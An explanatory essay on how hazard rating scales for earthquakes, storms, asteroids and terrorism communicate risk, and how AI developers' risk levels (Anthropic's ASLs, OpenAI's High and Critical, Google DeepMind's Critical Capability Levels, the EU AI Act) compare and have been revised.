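# What hazard rating scales for asteroids, volcanoes and storms teach about communicating levels of AI risk

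## What is a hazard rating scale, and what is it for?

A hazard rating scale is a short, ordered list of levels that specialists use to grade a danger. Each level is labelled with a number, word or colour and has a written description of the cases that belong in it. Seismologists grade earthquakes this way, astronomers grade asteroids, weather services grade storms, and since 2023 some AI companies have graded their own models. The level given to a storm or model is its rating, and the line between two levels is a threshold. Each rating is based on technical work, such as an orbit calculation or a series of laboratory tests, that most people who rely on the rating will never read.

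### Hazard, exposure and risk

People use "hazard" and "risk" almost interchangeably in everyday speech. IOSH's *Understanding risk assessment*, a beginner's guide from a British professional body for workplace safety, uses a wet floor to distinguish them. In a supermarket, for example, a puddle is a hazard because it could cause harm. The risk combines the likelihood that someone slips on it with how badly they could be hurt. Blocking off the aisle makes a fall less likely but leaves the hazard in place, while mopping up the puddle removes both the hazard and the risk.

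The barrier reduces exposure. *Understanding disaster risk*, on the United Nations' disaster reduction website PreventionWeb, uses that word for the people, buildings and other assets in a hazard's way. When the shop is locked and empty, the puddle poses no risk because no one is exposed to it. PreventionWeb also lists vulnerability, meaning whatever makes people more susceptible to harm. The same puddle poses a greater risk in a hospital corridor used by patients recovering from hip replacements, because a fall is more likely to injure them.

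Probability is how likely the harm is within a stated period, and it depends on how long that period is. If 1,000 shoppers cross the puddle each day and one in 2,000 slips and falls, the chance of at least one fall is about 39 percent over a day and 97 percent over a week. Severity is how bad the harm would be if it happened, which here ranges from a bruise to a broken hip.

The United States Geological Survey's *What is the difference between hazard and risk?* explains that some specialists combine the two by multiplying them. If one fall in 50 breaks a bone, the puddle causes a fracture every hundred days on average. With the barrier up, only 20 members of staff cross each day, and the average wait for a fracture grows to nearly fourteen years, although the floor is just as wet. The barrier is a safeguard, a measure that makes the hazard less likely to cause harm.

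Multiplication is one of several conventions for expressing risk. PreventionWeb expresses disaster risk as the likelihood of loss within a given period. In *Steps needed to manage risk*, Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, tells employers to decide how likely harm is and how serious it could be, and to take account of existing controls. Under all of these conventions, a rating of the puddle alone measures only the hazard, and a rating of risk must also include the shoppers and the barrier.

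### Past events, forecasts and alerts

Public hazard scales come in three kinds. Some grade an event by the harm it caused, as the supermarket might grade each fall in an accident book by the injury. Others estimate how likely an event is, as a supervisor might estimate each morning the chance of a fall that day. The third kind requires people to act, as a sign might require staff to close an aisle.

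An after-the-event scale rates what has already happened. The Volcanic Explosivity Index, for example, grades eruptions. A forecast scale rates harm that may still come, as the Torino scale does for asteroids that might hit the Earth. An alert level is a stage of warning that officials tie, formally or in practice, to protective action. Volcano observatories issue alert levels for restless volcanoes. The same volcano can have an alert level before it erupts and an index number afterwards, once geologists have measured the ash.

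Ratings of past events, forecasts and alert levels fail in different ways. If a rating of a past eruption is wrong, a geologist can correct it by re-measuring the ash. A forecast is harder to check, because a supervisor who said there was a one in five chance of someone falling wasn't wrong just because nobody fell. An alert level can be accurate and still useless if the people who hear it don't know what to do.

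The security writer Bruce Schneier criticised the colour-coded terrorism alert that the United States introduced after the attacks of September 2001 for that last failure. *Modifying the Color-Coded Threat Alert System* compares its five colours with DEFCON, the American military's five readiness levels. Units take specific actions whenever the DEFCON level changes, but the colours had no particular actions attached, and in 2003 Schneier judged them useless to the public.

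### Ordered steps and multiplying steps

Most scales number their levels, and numbers invite arithmetic. Whether the arithmetic means anything depends on how the scale's designers chose the steps.

Suppose a scale grades a floor 1 for dry, 2 for damp, 3 for wet and 4 for flooded. A flooded floor is worse than a damp one, but the grades don't show that it is twice as bad. The psychologist Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, called this an ordinal scale and gave the hardness of minerals as the classic example. A mineral ranks above another if it scratches it, but the ranks don't show how much harder it is. Stevens's test is whether the numbers can be swapped for any others that keep the order. The floor scale passes, since grades of 1, 2, 7 and 40 would work as well. Stevens also warned that a mean taken on an ordinal scale is wrong to the extent that the steps between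 grades are unequal.

On a logarithmic scale the steps do have a fixed size, but each one multiplies a quantity where a ruler would add to it. Earthquake magnitude is the familiar case. According to USGS's *Earthquake Magnitude, Energy Release, and Shaking Intensity*, each whole step means ten times the wave height on the instrument's trace and about 32 times the energy. The 32 follows from the definition of moment magnitude, the version that seismologists now prefer to the older Richter scale:

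magnitude = ⅔ × (log₁₀ of the seismic moment − 9.1)

The seismic moment is the stiffness of the rock, times the area of fault that slipped, times the distance it slipped. When the magnitude rises by 1, the base-10 logarithm of the moment rises by 1.5, so the moment grows by a factor of 10 to the power 1.5, or about 32. A rise of 2 in magnitude multiplies the moment by 1,000, and a rise of 4 multiplies it by a million.

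Readers who treat earthquake magnitude as an ordinary quantity will badly underestimate how much stronger one earthquake is than another. *What Earthquake Maps Should Really Look Like* (Bullard, 2015) uses the example of magnitudes 4 and 8, where the larger sounds only twice as strong.

| Magnitude | Size relative to magnitude 4, if the numbers were ordinary quantities | Actual wave height, relative to magnitude 4 | Actual energy, relative to magnitude 4 |
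|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.25 times | 10 times | about 32 times |
| 6 | 1.5 times | 100 times | 1,000 times |
| 7 | 1.75 times | 1,000 times | about 32,000 times |
| 8 | 2 times | 10,000 times | 1,000,000 times |

By the last row, the reader has underestimated the energy by a factor of 500,000. Seismologists have long known about this problem. In USGS's *An earthquake strength scale for the media and the public* (1990), one seismologist admitted that the profession did "a pretty poor job" of explaining itself, and gave magnitude as the main example.

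The same mistake can misdirect money. If the supermarket's fall-frequency scale multiplies by five at each step, levels 1 to 4 could stand for 1, 5, 25 and 125 falls a decade. The manager can afford one non-slip mat, which would lower the rating by one level in either the entrance hall (from 4 to 3) or the stockroom (from 2 to 1). But it would prevent 100 falls a decade in the hall and only four in the stockroom.

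Britain's National Risk Register, the government's public list of threats to the country, used labels of this type in 2017. It numbered its likelihood bands 1 to 5, although each band was five times as likely as the one below. In *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021) tested whether the numbering matters. They gave 1,273 British adults descriptions of flood risks on a scale with fivefold steps. Some saw the levels labelled 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and others saw 1, 5, 25, 125, 625, and the researchers told both groups that each level was five times the last. On 18 questions comparing risks, the first group averaged 7.61 correct answers and the second 10.39. The second group still did better when the researchers excluded questions that people could answer by reading a ratio straight off the labels. However, it was slightly worse at identifying which level a risk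 was on.

So explaining the 1-to-5 labels in small print did not stop people from misreading them. Training also helps only partly. Sutherland and colleagues cite a survey of professional ecologists in which 56 percent correctly read graphs with logarithmic axes, against 93 percent for ordinary ones. People who live with the hazard make the same mistake. Average damage in a category 5 hurricane is about 144 times that in category 1, but when Stewart (2008), in *Perceptions of Hurricane Destructiveness and Self-Reported Likelihood of Evacuation*, asked Gulf Coast residents how damage grows with category, 40 percent described roughly a straight line and 16 percent steady exponential growth. The other 44 percent described damage rising sharply and then levelling off, possibly because the survey capped answers at 1,000.

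### What a short scale gains and what it discards

Hazard scales use levels instead of just giving the underlying figures mostly because people have to act on the ratings quickly, often while doing something else. A shift manager who sees a 4 on the sheet can close the aisle without reading the supervisor's notes, and can remember the 4 when the next shift arrives. Levels also let strangers coordinate. In 2006 the International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, standardised a colour code for volcanoes so that an airline dispatcher whose route crosses several countries can read every volcano's status in the same terms.

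Levels also help people plan. *Colorful Language* (Ernst, Ripberger and colleagues, 2021) describes the US Storm Prediction Center's thunderstorm and tornado outlook, which turns probabilities into five tiers: Marginal, Slight, Enhanced, Moderate and High. Emergency managers use the top two tiers as triggers for their own operations. When the Center revised the scale in 2014, the managers and the head of the federal emergency agency insisted that it keep those two unchanged.

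A rating scale loses information, partly because it groups a range of values into each level. One likelihood band in Britain's register runs from 1 to 5 percent and the next from 5 to 25 percent. A flood with a 1.1 percent chance gets the same level as one with a 4.9 percent chance, which is more than four times as likely. A flood with a 5.1 percent chance gets the next level up, though it is barely more likely than the one at 4.9 percent. Any scale with thresholds hides large differences within a level and exaggerates small ones across a threshold. Adding levels reduces the problem but also takes away some of the brevity that makes the scale useful.

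Designers also leave some information out of a scale. Magnitude is a single number for a whole earthquake, but the shaking differs from place to place. USGS compares the magnitude 6.7 earthquake at Northridge, California, with the 6.8 at Nisqually, Washington State. Despite its lower magnitude, Northridge shook the ground harder and over a wider area, because the rock broke 3 to 11 miles down, compared with 30 to 36 miles at Nisqually.

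The storm outlook's five tiers reflected how much severe weather to expect, so a day with one or two violent tornadoes could rate below a day with widespread but modest wind damage. In February 2026, after more than four years of internal testing by forecasters, the National Weather Service (2026) added a separate rating, Conditional Intensity, for how violent any storms that form are likely to be. This adds information about intensity that the five tiers left out, but it also gives every user a second rating to read.

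### One label, several audiences

A hazard rating has to serve specialists, officials and the public with one label, and it seldom serves them equally well. Specialists want the rating to be precise and to match their data. Officials such as mayors, fire chiefs and regulators want to know whether a threshold for action has been crossed. Members of the public mostly want to know whether they are in danger and what to do about it.

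A task force reviewed the terrorism colours and presented its findings to the Homeland Security Advisory Council, a panel that advises the US government. The council's *Summary of Teleconference Held on September 15, 2009* (2009) reports that the system had worked reasonably well for first responders, who were in constant contact with the department and knew what it expected of them, but poorly for the general public. The colours meant something to people who had agreed elsewhere on what each one required, which qualifies Schneier's verdict but does not overturn it. The task force split evenly on whether to keep colours at all, but it recommended that every public alert include steps people could take.

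The Storm Prediction Center designed its outlook for use inside government, but television and social media later carried it to the public. Ernst and colleagues asked 3,006 American adults to rank the outlook's five risk words. Only 6.8 percent gave the official order, compared with the less than 1 percent expected from guessing. The most common answer, given by 16.8 percent, was Slight, Marginal, Moderate, Enhanced, High. It misplaces Marginal and Enhanced, which the Center added in 2014, partly because emergency managers wanted finer detail at the lower end. Each of the eight most common answers puts the three older words in the right order. The revision that helped emergency managers seems to have confused the public, although nobody ran the same survey before 2014 to compare.

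People's understanding of the words also varies with their numeracy. Using a statistical model, Ernst and colleagues estimated that the least numerate respondents had about a 6 percent chance of ordering the words correctly, compared with 16 percent for the most numerate. The National Weather Service now plans to emphasise colours and numbers over words. The numbers look safer than the colours, since only 11.7 percent of respondents put the colours in the official order, and the most common answer placed red above magenta. However, respondents saw the colours without a map. On the real outlook, higher-risk areas sit inside lower-risk ones, which probably helps people work out the order.

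AI developers and governments have adopted risk levels for reasons similar to those of emergency managers. In *Risk Tiers*, a memo from a meeting of experts at Oxford, Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) argue that levels commit a company in advance to specific safeguards once a model reaches a certain level, and let the public see how much risk society is accepting. They also found that organisations had taken different and sometimes incompatible approaches, which made it hard to compare systems from different developers.

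## What do today's AI risk levels measure?

Much of the incompatibility between AI risk levels comes from differences in what the scales grade. Anthropic uses its levels for sets of safeguards, OpenAI and Google DeepMind use theirs for what a model can do, and the European Union mostly grades what people use a system for. Readers could therefore mistake names such as "ASL-3", "High" and "high-risk" for equivalent ratings when they describe different things.

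### Safeguards, capabilities and uses

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published the first of these scales, its AI Safety Levels (ASLs), in September 2023. The name echoes laboratory biosafety levels, where level 3 means a set of precautions such as controlled airflow and self-closing doors. The changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) defines ASLs as "groups of technical and operational safeguards". Until October 2024 the term also referred to models, which is probably why people still talk about "an ASL-3 model".

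The ASL-3 safeguards include filters that block dangerous questions and answers, rewards for outsiders who find ways around the filters, and security against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who had the weights could run the model without the filters. In a post about the policy's third version, Anthropic (2026) says it first used these safeguards in May 2025.

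ASL-3 is a set of safeguards that Anthropic applies when a model crosses a capability threshold, such as being able to help people with basic technical training make a biological weapon. Anthropic also applies them when it can't tell whether a model has crossed the threshold. People who hear that a Claude model has ASL-3 protection therefore learn how Anthropic guards it, but can only guess at what it can do.

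OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, grades the capability directly. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines High as "capabilities that significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm". A risk vector is a route to harm, and severe harm means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The level above, Critical, is for capabilities that could open a route to severe harm with no real precedent. OpenAI assigns levels separately for biology and chemistry, for cybersecurity and for AI self-improvement, so a model can be High in one area and reach neither level in another.

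OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model rated High, and must secure the model while developing it. If a model is rated Critical, the safeguards must be in place during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it.

Google DeepMind also grades capability. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines Critical Capability Levels as those at which a model, "absent mitigation measures", "may pose heightened risk of severe harm". When a model reaches one, the company recommends a standard of security for the weights. It also writes a safety case, an evidence-based argument that safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level, and reviews it before any outside release. The word "Critical" can mislead readers who compare the two companies, because OpenAI uses it for the upper of its two levels, while Google DeepMind uses it for every main threshold, including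 some that seem closer to OpenAI's High.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sorts AI systems mainly by how they are used. It bans a few uses, such as some kinds of social scoring. It lists others as high-risk, including systems "intended to be used for the recruitment or selection of natural persons". The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, document how it works, allow for human oversight, and show that it meets the rules before putting it on the market. For chatbots and deepfakes, the main duty is disclosure, and most other systems carry almost no duties. The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, but lawmakers assigned most uses to a level in advance. A simple program that ranks job applicants therefore normally falls into a higher risk level than a far more capable model that helps someone plan a holiday.

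One category in the Act, the general-purpose model with "systemic risk", does depend on capability. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations belongs in this category. The developer must test the model, reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document from the one that defines High and Critical, describes how the company meets these duties. A single OpenAI model could therefore be rated High for biology, be classed as a systemic risk under European law, and become part of a high-risk system once an employer uses it to sort job applications.

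### Biology, side by side

Biology is the easiest area in which to test whether the companies' levels can be compared, because all three companies have thresholds there. The table lists what a model must be able to do to reach each threshold and how the company responds when one does.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets help, at the lower threshold | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | Actors with low to medium resources |
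| What the model helps them do | Create known biological or chemical threats | Make or obtain, and deploy, weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage | Cause additional expected harm at severe scale, including with radiological or nuclear weapons |
| Compared with | The tools available in 2021 | No stated baseline | A world without generative AI |
| What follows | Safeguards and security at OpenAI's "High standard" | ASL-3 protections or better | Raised security for the weights, and a safety case before outside release |
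| Upper threshold | An expert could develop a highly dangerous new threat, or the model could produce a regulated or new one with no human involved | A well-resourced team could develop a new weapon without one of the few hundred specialists it would otherwise need | None |
| What follows | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | At least ASL-3 protections, covering more kinds of use | |

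OpenAI's and Anthropic's lower thresholds are similar. Both concern amateurs and existing weapons, so a model that crossed one would probably cross the other. However, OpenAI's threshold covers helping someone create a weapon, while Anthropic's wording also includes deploying it, which may be the harder step for some weapons.

The upper thresholds differ more. A model that could run a laboratory's robots and make a known, legally controlled pathogen from start to finish without human help would be Critical under OpenAI's definition. OpenAI would have to stop developing it until the company had worked out what safeguards such a model needs. Under Anthropic's definition, the same model would cross only the lower threshold because the pathogen isn't new, so Anthropic would continue as before, with its ASL-3 protections in place.

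Even a model that crossed both upper thresholds would lead to different actions. Anthropic recommends tougher measures for the industry as a whole, including security at roughly level 4 on a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND, but it does not commit to reaching that standard alone.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's definitions describe tasks, and a tester could in principle check whether a model helps with them. Google DeepMind's definition instead refers to additional expected harm, which also depends on how many people would try to misuse the model and how well society would cope. So two assessors could agree about everything the model can do and still disagree about whether it has reached the level.

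Cybersecurity is harder to compare because the latest version of Anthropic's policy, 3.4, has no threshold for it, so a Claude model with no cyber rating may still be excellent at hacking. OpenAI has two cyber levels. A model is High if it can, for example, automate a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. It is Critical if it can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. Google DeepMind has one cyber level, for models that help enough with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm at severe scale. Readers can't tell from that wording whether the level is closer to OpenAI's High or its Critical.

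*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a research group that tests AI models, finds that companies' policies share many parts, such as conditions for halting development, but treats each policy as a distinct approach. The Michael Dukakis Institute, which wants a public registry of AI capabilities, objects that OpenAI both sets its "Critical" threshold and judges whether a model meets it, so outsiders can't say what the rating corresponds to on other companies' scales. This is slightly too pessimistic for biology, where a careful reader can compare the definitions clause by clause and find where they differ, as with the robot laboratory. But "High", "ASL-3" and "Critical Capability Level" can't be treated as equivalent ratings and used to rank the companies' models.

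### How the companies revised their scales

The levels have also changed since the companies introduced them. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, had four levels: Low, Medium, High and Critical. AGORA, a database of AI policies, describes the framework in its entry *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* as limiting what the company could develop or deploy according to "risk levels". In April 2025 OpenAI dropped Low and Medium, which had triggered no particular action, because they "were not operationally involved in the execution of our Preparedness work". The accompanying announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), presents High and Critical as thresholds that each map to specific commitments.

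This is a good reason if levels are meant only to trigger action inside the company. But outsiders used the lower levels to see how close models were getting to the threshold. In 2024 OpenAI rated its GPT-4o model Low in the category that includes biological weapons, and its later o1 model Medium. On the present scale neither model would have a level, so the scale would not show the increase. The Storm Prediction Center, by contrast, added a low level, Marginal, to its outlook.

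OpenAI also narrowed what it tracks. An area now has to meet five criteria: the harm must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what existing tools allow, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Persuasion, which the 2023 version had covered, did not meet the severity criterion, and OpenAI moved it to its usage rules. Five months later, Google DeepMind's *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced a new Critical Capability Level for models that could change people's beliefs and behaviour on a large scale in high-stakes settings. Both companies were looking at the same kind of model and harm, so when a company's ratings leave out a harm, that may reflect its choice of categories more than anything about its models.

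The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that the revision's five criteria leave out any danger that nobody has yet named or learned to measure, and that OpenAI relies too much on ordinary layers of safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post, praises the clearer account of how tests and safeguards fit together, but complains that OpenAI never states how sure it must be that the safeguards work, so the framework is not much of a commitment. The forum post's objection seems more damaging. OpenAI can add a category when it learns of a new danger, but its requirement that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk sets no standard that an outsider could find it failing to meet.

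Anthropic's scale has changed more often and more deeply. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company's first policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. The ASLs were to form a single sequence, with the higher levels defined later. In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a promise to define tests for the next level by the time it had built models at the current one. It had concluded that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". A model might be close to helping with a new weapon but far from automating research, and a single sequence of levels cannot show that difference.

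Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and gave three reasons in its post. First, the thresholds had turned out far more ambiguous than it expected, which weakened the public case that a model was dangerous. Second, governments had moved slowly, in a political climate that favoured competitiveness over regulation. Third, one company might be unable to achieve some of the safeguards that higher levels would need. Anthropic cites as an example RAND's judgement that the highest level of security for model weights is not currently possible. Anthropic says it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that compliance was easy, but that this would have defeated the purpose.

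The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. ASLs now describe only the safeguards on existing models. For future capabilities, Anthropic asks for "a strong argument" that the danger is under control, because it had found a list of required controls too rigid. The company also promised Risk Reports every three to six months that assess the risk remaining after safeguards, with outside review in some cases.

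One can object that Anthropic has replaced a firm promise with a softer one. *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the version in force before the rewrite, publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic now says it "cannot commit" to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own, and describes the goals in its published safety roadmap as targets it will grade itself against. It argues that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful will set the pace. It has also kept some conditional commitments. For example, it will delay development as needed if it has a clear lead in highly capable models and can't yet make a strong argument that the risk is contained.

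Only part of Anthropic's case is about measurement. Ambiguous tests are a reason to report uncertainty more openly, and the Risk Reports may do that better than a level could. Because acting alone is difficult, Anthropic also has a reason to promise less, and it would have that reason even if the tests were perfect. A reader who sees only that Anthropic no longer defines ASL-4 can't tell which of these reasons explains the change. Anthropic concedes that under the new approach, one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may be very different from another's.

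Anthropic has continued to make small revisions. Version 3.4, effective from July 2026, is the ninth version in under three years. In May 2026 the company rewrote its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons, and in July it changed its threshold for automated AI research for the second time in four months. Because the thresholds change, a statement that a model is below one of them strictly needs to specify the version.

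Google DeepMind has published four versions of its Frontier Safety Framework since May 2024. In September 2025 it narrowed its levels to the threats it thought needed the strictest treatment, and in April 2026 it added Tracked Capability Levels below them for harm that is "significant" but not "severe". *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a GovAI staff member, welcomes the earlier warning but points out that in biology only those two adjectives separate the new level from the old one, and that the company doesn't explain how they differ in practice.

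OpenAI's scale is due to change next. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI said it would "evolve" the framework to bring its safeguards together across training and deployment, and to reflect what future models can do and where they operate. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that most of the existing document dates from 2023, and that models are now approaching or reaching critical thresholds that OpenAI had only imagined then.

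### From a capability level to a risk

None of the company levels above measures risk. OpenAI's procedure shows this most clearly. To decide whether a model reaches the High level, OpenAI tests a version that almost never refuses dangerous requests, on the strongest settings, to find out what a determined attacker could get from it. The company deliberately leaves safeguards out of this measurement and examines them in a separate report, which also estimates the remaining risk.

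A model rated at a lower level can pose a greater risk, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose ten million people use a model rated High for biology, and each year one in a million of them seeks its help with a weapon. That makes ten attempts a year. If safeguards stop 99 percent of them, one attempt gets through every ten years on average. Suppose a second model, with as many users and attempts, falls below the High threshold and gives useful help in only one attempt in 20, but its developer has published the weights with no safeguards. Someone gets useful help from it every two years on average. The second model is successfully misused five times as often, so it poses the greater risk if each misuse does more than a fifth as much harm.

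A higher capability level means a higher risk only if everything else stays the same, and it usually doesn't, because companies add safeguards when a model reaches a higher level. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether someone can misuse a model to build a biological weapon depends on the developer's safeguards and how the developer tests them.

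Google DeepMind has separate names for the two quantities. Its "inherent risk assessment" covers what a model might do without appropriate safeguards, and its "residual risk assessment" covers the risk that remains once they are in place. The Critical Capability Level belongs to the inherent risk assessment. Anthropic's Risk Reports come closest to a public statement of residual risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues for instance that expected harm from the misaligned behaviour Anthropic already knows about is low, and ends its analysis of misalignment with an overall assessment. But a level fits into a headline much more easily than an argument of that length.

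Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) compared a risk level measured after safeguards with one measured before them. It reported that OpenAI would consider releasing models it judged to be "high risk" if it had taken appropriate steps to reduce the dangers, whereas previously it would release nothing above "medium risk". OpenAI's 2023 framework scored each model both before and after safeguards, and the limit of Medium applied to the score after them. In the 2025 framework, High describes the model before safeguards. The change from Medium to High therefore doesn't show that OpenAI raised the amount of risk it would accept by a whole level, though the article makes it sound that way.

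OpenAI may still have loosened its rules, though readers can't tell from the level names whether it did. It replaced a fixed ceiling on the final score with a judgement about whether safeguards are sufficient, and a company under commercial pressure could find that standard easier to meet.

The article's headline added a second confusion by reporting that OpenAI no longer saw mass manipulation as a critical risk. In everyday English, that fairly describes dropping persuasion from the framework. But to a reader who knows the scale, it suggests that persuasion used to be rated Critical, a rating OpenAI had never given any model in any category.

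OpenAI has slipped too, as journalists have. Its announcement of the 2025 revision refers to a rival releasing a "high-risk system", but the framework's term is "High or Critical capability". The European Union adds to the confusion by using "high-risk" for recruitment software. Some of the wording was more careful by September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) used the full phrase "the Critical level of cybersecurity capability" in its second sentence. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* explained that ordinary users could not simply ask the model to attack well-protected systems, because the standard version refuses the more advanced tasks.

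## Can one number combine how likely a harm is with how bad it would be?

The capability levels that AI companies use leave out how likely harm is. In the 1990s, asteroid scientists chose to include likelihood in their Torino scale, which gives the public one number for both the probability of a collision and how bad it would be. Astronomers can calculate both far better than anyone can for AI, so AI ratings that combine them will probably share any problems the Torino scale has and add others.

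### How the Torino scale works

Richard Binzel, a planetary scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, began thinking about an asteroid hazard scale in the early 1990s. According to *Astronomers Revise Torino Scale Asteroid Advisory System* (Rayl, 2005), he won the astronomer Carl Sagan's support for the idea and published a first version in the Planetary Society's magazine in 1995. Astronomers discussed it but did not take it up. Binzel brought a revised version to a workshop in Torino, Italy, in 1999, and a working group of the International Astronomical Union adopted it.

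To rate a newly found asteroid, an astronomer first estimates the probability of a collision. A few nights of observations leave many possible orbits, and the probability is roughly the share of them in which the asteroid hits the Earth. The astronomer then estimates the energy of the impact, which is half the asteroid's mass times the square of its speed. The speed follows from the orbit, but the astronomer usually has to infer the mass from how bright the asteroid looks. Chesley, Chodas and colleagues (2002), in *Quantifying the Risk Posed by Potential Earth Impacts*, estimate that the mass is usually wrong by a factor of about two. The probability can be wrong by a factor of ten or more, though the error is generally much smaller.

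The two figures give a point on a chart, with energy on one axis and probability on the other. Binzel divided the chart into regions and gave each a level from 0 to 10. NASA now describes the levels roughly as follows.

| Level | Zone | How likely a collision is, and what it could do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | White: no hazard | Effectively no chance of a collision, or an object too small to do much damage |
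| 1 | Green: normal | Collision extremely unlikely |
| 2 | Yellow: meriting attention by astronomers | A somewhat close pass, with a collision very unlikely |
| 3 | Yellow | At least a 1 percent chance of local destruction |
| 4 | Yellow | At least a 1 percent chance of regional devastation |
| 5 | Orange: threatening | Serious but uncertain threat of regional devastation |
| 6 | Orange | Serious but uncertain threat of global catastrophe |
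| 7 | Orange | Unprecedented but uncertain threat of global catastrophe |
| 8 | Red: certain collision | Local destruction |
| 9 | Red | Regional devastation |
| 10 | Red | Global catastrophe |

Levels 4 to 7 are all for asteroids that could devastate a region or the whole world. An asteroid capable only of local destruction, such as 2024 YR4, which reached level 3 in 2025, would therefore jump from 3 to 8 if astronomers became certain that it would hit. Binzel also ranked certainty above size. A certain hit by a 10-megaton asteroid (one that releases as much energy as 10 million tons of TNT) would get level 8, while a 50% chance of a hit by a million-megaton asteroid would get 7 at most, although the second threat would release 50,000 times as much energy on average.

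Very different asteroids can also share a level. Chesley and colleagues list potential impacts by 1997 XF11 and 2000 SG344 at level 1. The first asteroid is about 1.7 kilometres across and would release some 240,000 megatons. Based on the observations available in March 1998, it had a 1 in 50,000 chance of hitting the Earth in 2040. The second is about 40 metres across, would release 1.1 megatons, and at one stage had a 1 in 500 chance of hitting in 2030. It only just qualifies for level 1, because anything below one megaton gets level 0 however likely it is to hit. Its estimated mass could be wrong by a factor of two, so it could easily have belonged at level 0.

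Binzel left the date of the impact out of the calculation. As Chesley and colleagues point out, a collision 90 days away gets the same level as a similar one 90 years away. The descriptions of the levels now include some information about timing. At levels 3 and 4, for example, NASA suggests that the public pay attention only if the encounter is less than a decade away. Anyone who hears only the number misses that condition.

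### New words for the same numbers

The scale's first wording frightened people. Level 1 originally covered "events meriting careful monitoring". Astronomers meant that they should keep tracking an object with a small chance of hitting Earth, but Binzel told Rayl that the public took it to mean that scientists were worried and trying to find out whether everyone was going to die. The original description of levels 2 to 4, "meriting concern", left readers to guess whose concern it meant.

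Binzel spent about a year rewriting the descriptions with dozens of other astronomers. The new version appeared in a book chapter in late 2004 and reached the press in April 2005. It described level 1 as a routine discovery that "poses no unusual level of danger", and levels 2 to 4 as meriting "attention by astronomers". The descriptions of the lower levels also included a note that new observations would probably bring the asteroid down to 0. The calculations stayed "exactly the same", Binzel said in MIT News' *Revised asteroid scale aids understanding of impact risk*, so no asteroid changed level because of the revision.

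Astronomers needed the new wording almost at once, in December 2004, when they calculated that asteroid 2004 MN4, later named Apophis, had about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2029. It was rated level 4, still the highest rating any asteroid has had. Further tracking then ruled out the 2029 collision, as readers of the level 4 description would have expected.

Even after the revision, writers mixed up the scale's lowest levels. MIT News reported in April 2005 that Apophis had dropped to level 1, "effectively removing any chance of collision". That phrase better fits level 0, which NASA defines as a chance that is "effectively zero". The Los Angeles Times' *Asteroid Danger Scale Revised to Be Less Alarming* reported that Apophis had dropped to level 0.

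Nobody seems to have measured whether the new wording alarms fewer people. Binzel consulted astronomers, but neither Rayl nor MIT News mentions a trial of either version on the public. When asked whether the scale had done well with Apophis, Binzel left it to individuals to decide. A trial would be cheap, since researchers could show half of a sample the old description of level 1 and the other half the new one, then ask everyone how worried they were. Judging by the wording alone, the revision was probably an improvement, because "careful monitoring" plainly meant different things to different readers.

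### Why specialists have a second scale

Chesley and colleagues needed a scale for deciding which of many improbable collisions deserved more telescope time and computation. The Torino scale puts most of these cases at 0. In 2001 they proposed the Palermo scale, which compares a potential impact with the background hazard, meaning the chance that some asteroid or comet of at least the same energy will hit before the date in question. The formula is

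Palermo value = log₁₀ [probability of the impact ÷ (background rate × years until the impact)]

where the background rate, in impacts per year, is 0.03 × (energy in megatons)^(−0.8). The negative exponent reflects the fact that larger impacts are rarer. A value of 0 means that the potential impact is exactly as likely as the background hazard, and each whole step up or down means a factor of ten.

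The two asteroids at Torino level 1 come out very differently.

| | 1997 XF11 | 2000 SG344 |
|---|---|---|
| Impact energy | 240,000 megatons | 1.1 megatons |
| Probability of the impact | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 500 |
| Background rate | 0.0000015 a year | 0.028 a year |
| Years until the impact, counted from 2002 | 38 | 28 |
| Background impacts expected by then | 0.000057 | 0.78 |
| Probability ÷ background impacts | 0.35 | 0.0026 |
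| Palermo value | −0.45 | −2.59 |

Impacts as large as XF11's would have been happen about once in 670,000 years, so the background chance of one by 2040 was about 1 in 18,000. XF11's own chance of hitting Earth was about a third of that, a noteworthy addition to the existing risk, though astronomers later used old photographs to rule out the collision. Impacts as large as SG344's would be happen about once in 36 years, so its 1 in 500 chance of hitting added very little.

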